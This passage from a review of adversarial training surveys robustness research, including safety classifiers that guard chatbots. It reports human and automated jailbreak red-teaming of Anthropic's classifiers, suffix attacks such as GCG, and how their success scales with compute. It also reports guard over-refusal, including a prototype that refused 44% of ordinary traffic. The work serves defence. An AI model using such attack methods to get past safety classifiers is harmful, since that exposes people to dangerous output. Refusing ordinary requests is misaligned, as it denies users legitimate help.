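The two theories also differ on how the amount of training data affects the loss of accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the loss shrinks as the training set grows, and they saw this on CIFAR10. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt when there were many. Both patterns can occur together, because the loss may grow at first and shrink later. A2T's results look more like those of Tsipras and colleagues, with gains on the three datasets of 8,500 to 30,000 texts and losses on SNLI's 550,000 pairs. But SNLI is also the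 dataset where substitutions most easily change the label. Training on SNLI subsets of different sizes would show whether the amount of data or the task is responsible.

If lack of data is the problem, unlabelled data can help. In robust self-training, an ordinary model first labels many new inputs, and a second model then trains adversarially on these and the original data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in their linear setting this removes the loss of accuracy entirely. On CIFAR10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% on ordinary photographs and from 45.8% to 58.5% under attack. Ordinary training still scored higher on ordinary photographs, at 95.2%. Unlabelled reviews are easy to find, so the method would suit sentiment classifiers. It would not fix wrong labels, because it still gives each altered text the original's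 label.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent results range from small gains to large losses. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of roughly 1 to 2% in ordinary accuracy across five models, along with 25 to 40% more training time. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), the adversarially trained model had an F1 of 0.671 on ordinary articles, slightly above the model without adversarial training. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) in a bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the test results. Yoo and Qi ran no such test. The low p-value makes it unlikely that the difference came from the choice of test articles, but the test doesn't account for chance variation in training because it doesn't retrain the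 models.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) reports the largest losses. Adding adversarial examples to the training data lowered accuracy on Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for BERT and 0.2 for RoBERTa.

The mix of labels may explain the contrast. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked Jigsaw comments were toxic, so at least 88% of BERT's 5,026 adversarial examples came from harmless comments. About half of the attacked ToxiGen statements were toxic. If the added training data had the same mix, the Jigsaw models would have learned to call more comments harmless, which would lower accuracy on a test set that is half toxic. Balancing the labels of the adversarial examples would be an easy way to test this.

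Accuracy on ordinary text also depends on the strength of the training. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses a single number, β, to trade ordinary accuracy against robustness, and the effect of changing it depended on both the network and the dataset. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) covers random corruption instead of attacks. Fine-tuning a small 10-layer model with half of each sequence corrupted lowered its accuracy on clean sequences from 99.9% to 99.7%. Training with 70% corruption lowered it to 92.2%, and training with 90% lowered it to 60.0%.

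*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that adversarial training often makes models more robust and also better at ranking ordinary search results. The gains are less consistent for models that score a language model's answers. These results partly reflect how Tamber and colleagues chose the strength of each method. They kept only settings that gave a lower loss on held-out data than ordinary training did, so the results exclude settings that did harm.

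This method also avoids most of the wrong-label problem. For misspellings, swapped words and unrelated inserted sentences, it penalises the model only when the altered text scores higher than the original. If a swap ruins a relevant passage, the model can score it lower without penalty.

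## Adversarial training of larger language models used as classifiers

Most of the classifiers described so far have between 100 and 400 million parameters and are used for tasks such as labeling film reviews, where a mistake does little harm. Developers now also use classifiers to determine whether a chatbot may answer a question about chemical weapons. These classifiers are often much larger, and a single missed case can do real harm.

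### A filter that must not miss an injury

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a harmless task as a stand-in for one where errors have serious consequences. A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. The classifier was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, so the experiment concerns the consequences of errors rather than model size.

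The first training set had 166,210 story snippets, a tenth of them with an injury. Three rounds of attacks followed:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand, trying to include injuries that the classifier would miss. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased these snippets. The researchers kept the 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which gave another 4,904.

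People then relabelled every example. Only about a third contained an injury, so assuming that all of them did would have made about two thirds of the labels wrong. The researchers also removed one original snippet for each adversarial one they added, so extra data can't explain the classifier's improvement.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
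| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to fool the classifier with new attacks, with or without the tool. Tests on stored examples also suggest that it improved robustness. The final classifier was robust to examples made against its predecessors, while examples made against the final classifier fooled the predecessors nearly as often as they fooled it. If the training had only exchanged old weaknesses for new ones, the predecessors would have done well on those examples.

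Performance on ordinary snippets did not change, but an improvement would have been hard to detect. Even before adversarial training, the classifier missed only two injuries, because the researchers had it reject anything with a predicted chance of injury above about 0.2%. With only two misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of misses runs from 0.01% to 0.3%.

The strict threshold also made the classifier reject a quarter of the harmless snippets. These rejections do little harm here, since the story generator can propose another sentence, and raters judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. They would matter more in a chatbot, where a person whose question is refused gets no replacement answer.

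### Later reservations

The researchers later said that their first public account of the project had been too positive. They had hoped for a classifier that let no injury through, but even random sampling turned up failures. One of them spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimated probability of an injury was 0.10%, below its threshold of 0.18%.

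One likely reason is that the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases. Their instructions were to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which is easy to do with an ambiguous injury, so the training data contained few blatant injuries. The researchers also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could repeat tactics that worked. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs in the contractors' examples, much as BiDAF had learned to recognise AddSent's distractors.

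The classifier had not even learned these examples well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out examples made with the tool as harmless, although most contained an injury. The researchers blamed the model's small size. If they were right, a larger model might have done better.

### Whether size alone brings robustness

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this on two families of language models. The Pythia models had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters once converted into classifiers, and the Qwen2.5 models had from 0.5 to 14 billion. Each learned a task from 20,000 examples:

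- Spam: whether an email is spam.
- IMDB: whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful and Harmless: in which of two conversations a chatbot is more helpful, or less harmful.
- PasswordMatch: whether two passwords are identical.
- WordLength: which of two words is longer.

The attacks add a short string to the text and leave the rest unchanged, as AddAny does. RandomToken picks the string at random, while GCG and the weaker BEAST search for one that causes a wrong answer. The string can't change the correct answer in PasswordMatch and WordLength, because the model is instructed to ignore whatever follows. The researchers checked samples from the other tasks by hand. Wrong labels are therefore much less of a problem than with word substitutions.

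Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all IMDB reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on WordLength size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam. Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so accuracy on ordinary text was a poor guide to robustness.

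Howe and colleagues also tested question-answering versions of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to refuse harmful questions. Robustness in these models rose steadily with size. They attribute the difference to the safety training, which larger models may absorb more easily.

### How fast larger models learn

Their adversarial training falls between the offline and per-epoch schedules. In each round, they attack the current model, add 200 altered texts to a growing pool, and train on 1,000 texts sampled from the pool and the original data. The sampling favours recent examples and those with a high loss. They also strengthen the attack from round to round, because a fixed attack would soon stop finding texts that fool the model.

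Five rounds of adversarial training, with 1,000 adversarial examples in total, cut the GCG attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. With N parameters, processing D tokens takes about 2ND operations for a forward pass and 4ND for a backward pass, so a round for the largest Pythia model takes about 1,500 times as much computation as one for the smallest. The larger model learned faster, but by much less than a factor of 1,500. Models that started out more robust stayed ahead during training, but the rest improved at a similar rate, so large models did not extend their lead.

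Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or rose during GCG training at every Pythia size. This fits the explanation that A2T-MLM lowered accuracy by introducing wrong labels, because adding a meaningless string to a review doesn't change its verdict, so the label stays correct.

### Attacks that the training did not include

On datasets other than IMDB, A2T's protection barely transferred to most other attacks. Howe and colleagues found that larger models' robustness transfers to some new attacks but not all.

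| Trained against | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, string at the end | The same attack with twice the search | Protection held at every size |
| GCG, string at the end | BEAST, string at the end | Protection held at every size |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models improved from above 95% to below 75% success for the attack; large models gained less |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | On Spam, large Pythia models kept most of their protection; small ones kept less |
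| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No Pythia model was reliably protected |

The last row shows that even a model with 11.6 billion parameters has the weakness that Wang and Bansal found in a reading model trained on distractors at the end of the passage. The evidence is weaker than for the other rows because the test was expensive and the researchers ran it with only one random seed. They also did not try placing the strings at random positions during training, which had solved the problem for Wang and Bansal.

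RandomToken's poor transfer to large models is harder to explain. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models improve by learning to spot odd strings, a simple skill that training on random strings is enough to develop. Large models may already have this skill and need stronger examples to improve further.

### The cost to each side

An attacker can usually buy success. In these experiments, the attack's success rate ρ rose smoothly with the computation κ spent on it, roughly according to

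$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

where c and a depend on the model, the task and the attack. If a were 1, doubling the computation would double the odds of success, raising a success rate of 1% to about 2% and one of 50% to 67%. A success rate therefore describes a single budget, and it should rise if the attacker can afford to search for longer.

Adversarially training Pythia models on Spam with a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for pretraining cut the success rate of attacks at one fixed computation budget from 50% to below 10%. But for every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for instance, a hundredfold increase in training would only increase the computation needed for an attack tenfold.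 The computation an attacker needed grew even more slowly when the attack placed its string in a position not used in training.

The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a sufficiently large model might eventually take more compute than defending it, though this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters. They also compare the compute used for the whole of training with the compute used to attack a single text. A defender trains the model once, however many attackers there are, while an attacker needs more compute for every new text unless one string works on many. The defender is therefore not necessarily losing overall, even though it loses ground each time both sides double their compute.

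### Classifiers that guard a chatbot

The most detailed results on safety classifiers come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful information it would otherwise refuse to give. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier before the chatbot to check requests and another after it to check replies as they appeared. A written list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution", guided a language model that wrote the training examples. Programs then translated and paraphrased the examples or reworked them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another language model wrote new attacks from descriptions of known ones. The data also included harmless requests, to limit false alarms.

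This is adversarial training in a broad sense. The published recipe has no automatic search for the current classifier's weaknesses. People looked for them by attacking early versions, and the developers adapted the classifiers when they noticed a vulnerability.

The two main results belong to different systems:

- Human attackers tested a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours on ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a method that answered all ten in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have used it in practice.
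- An improved system faced stored attacks only. On 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. On 5,000 real conversations it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

The fall from 86% to below 5% shows much wider transfer than A2T achieved. Size and variety probably both helped, since Sharma and colleagues found that robustness generally rose with the size of the classifier, the amount of data and the number of ways the data was altered. But these were stored attacks, so the figure is little evidence of robustness against a determined attacker.

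### Fresh attacks on a usable system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, another Anthropic paper. They paid people to attack four systems with low refusal rates. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

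| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused | Computation, earlier design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies (earlier design) | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
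| Linear probe first, classifier for suspicious cases | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the earlier design got answers to all eight questions, which nobody had managed against the 2025 prototype. Making the system usable had probably made it somewhat less robust, though the two tests also used different questions and guarded models. Attacks that evade a classifier can also make the guarded model's answers less accurate. Two attacks of the kind that evaded the earlier design lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

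The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the earlier design's, but the counts are tiny. If both were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found such attacks on the third system, using considerable effort and automated tools.

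The researchers credit the improved robustness mainly to letting one classifier read both sides of the conversation, not to a new source of adversarial examples. Varied training had not made up for information the classifiers lacked.

### False alarms

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of requests, so most of the drop came before the new designs. These rates include any requests that deserved refusal, and they average over traffic that mostly has nothing to do with weapons. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions.

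False-alarm rates are far higher on harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. *SoK* (2025), an independent comparison, found that one guard system wrongly flagged more than 20% of them. Guards that read the prompt and reply together raised far fewer false alarms than their prompt-only versions, which supports the change Anthropic made.

The guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) missed 3.3% of harmful prompts on one jailbreak test and wrongly flagged 9.05% of harmless ones. Still, 99% of its alarms were correct, because the test has roughly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the guard would raise about 90 false alarms for each correct one. The real ratio should be better, since most ordinary requests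 look less suspicious than those in the test. But when harmful requests are rare, a guard needs a very low false-alarm rate for most of its refusals to be justified.

Developers can also train the chatbot itself to resist attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports that two earlier methods for doing this made chatbots refuse many more harmless borderline requests. The paper's own method perturbs the model's internal activations and is related to embedding-space training. It improved robustness to six families of jailbreaks, without using examples from any of them in training, and kept refusals of harmless borderline requests comparatively rare.

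### Paying at every request

A2T adds computation only during training, and the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one. A guard adds computation to every request, however its developers trained it. The least compute-intensive of Anthropic's four systems limits this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the chatbot already computes. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. If the earlier design added about as much computation as the 2025 system, this one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.
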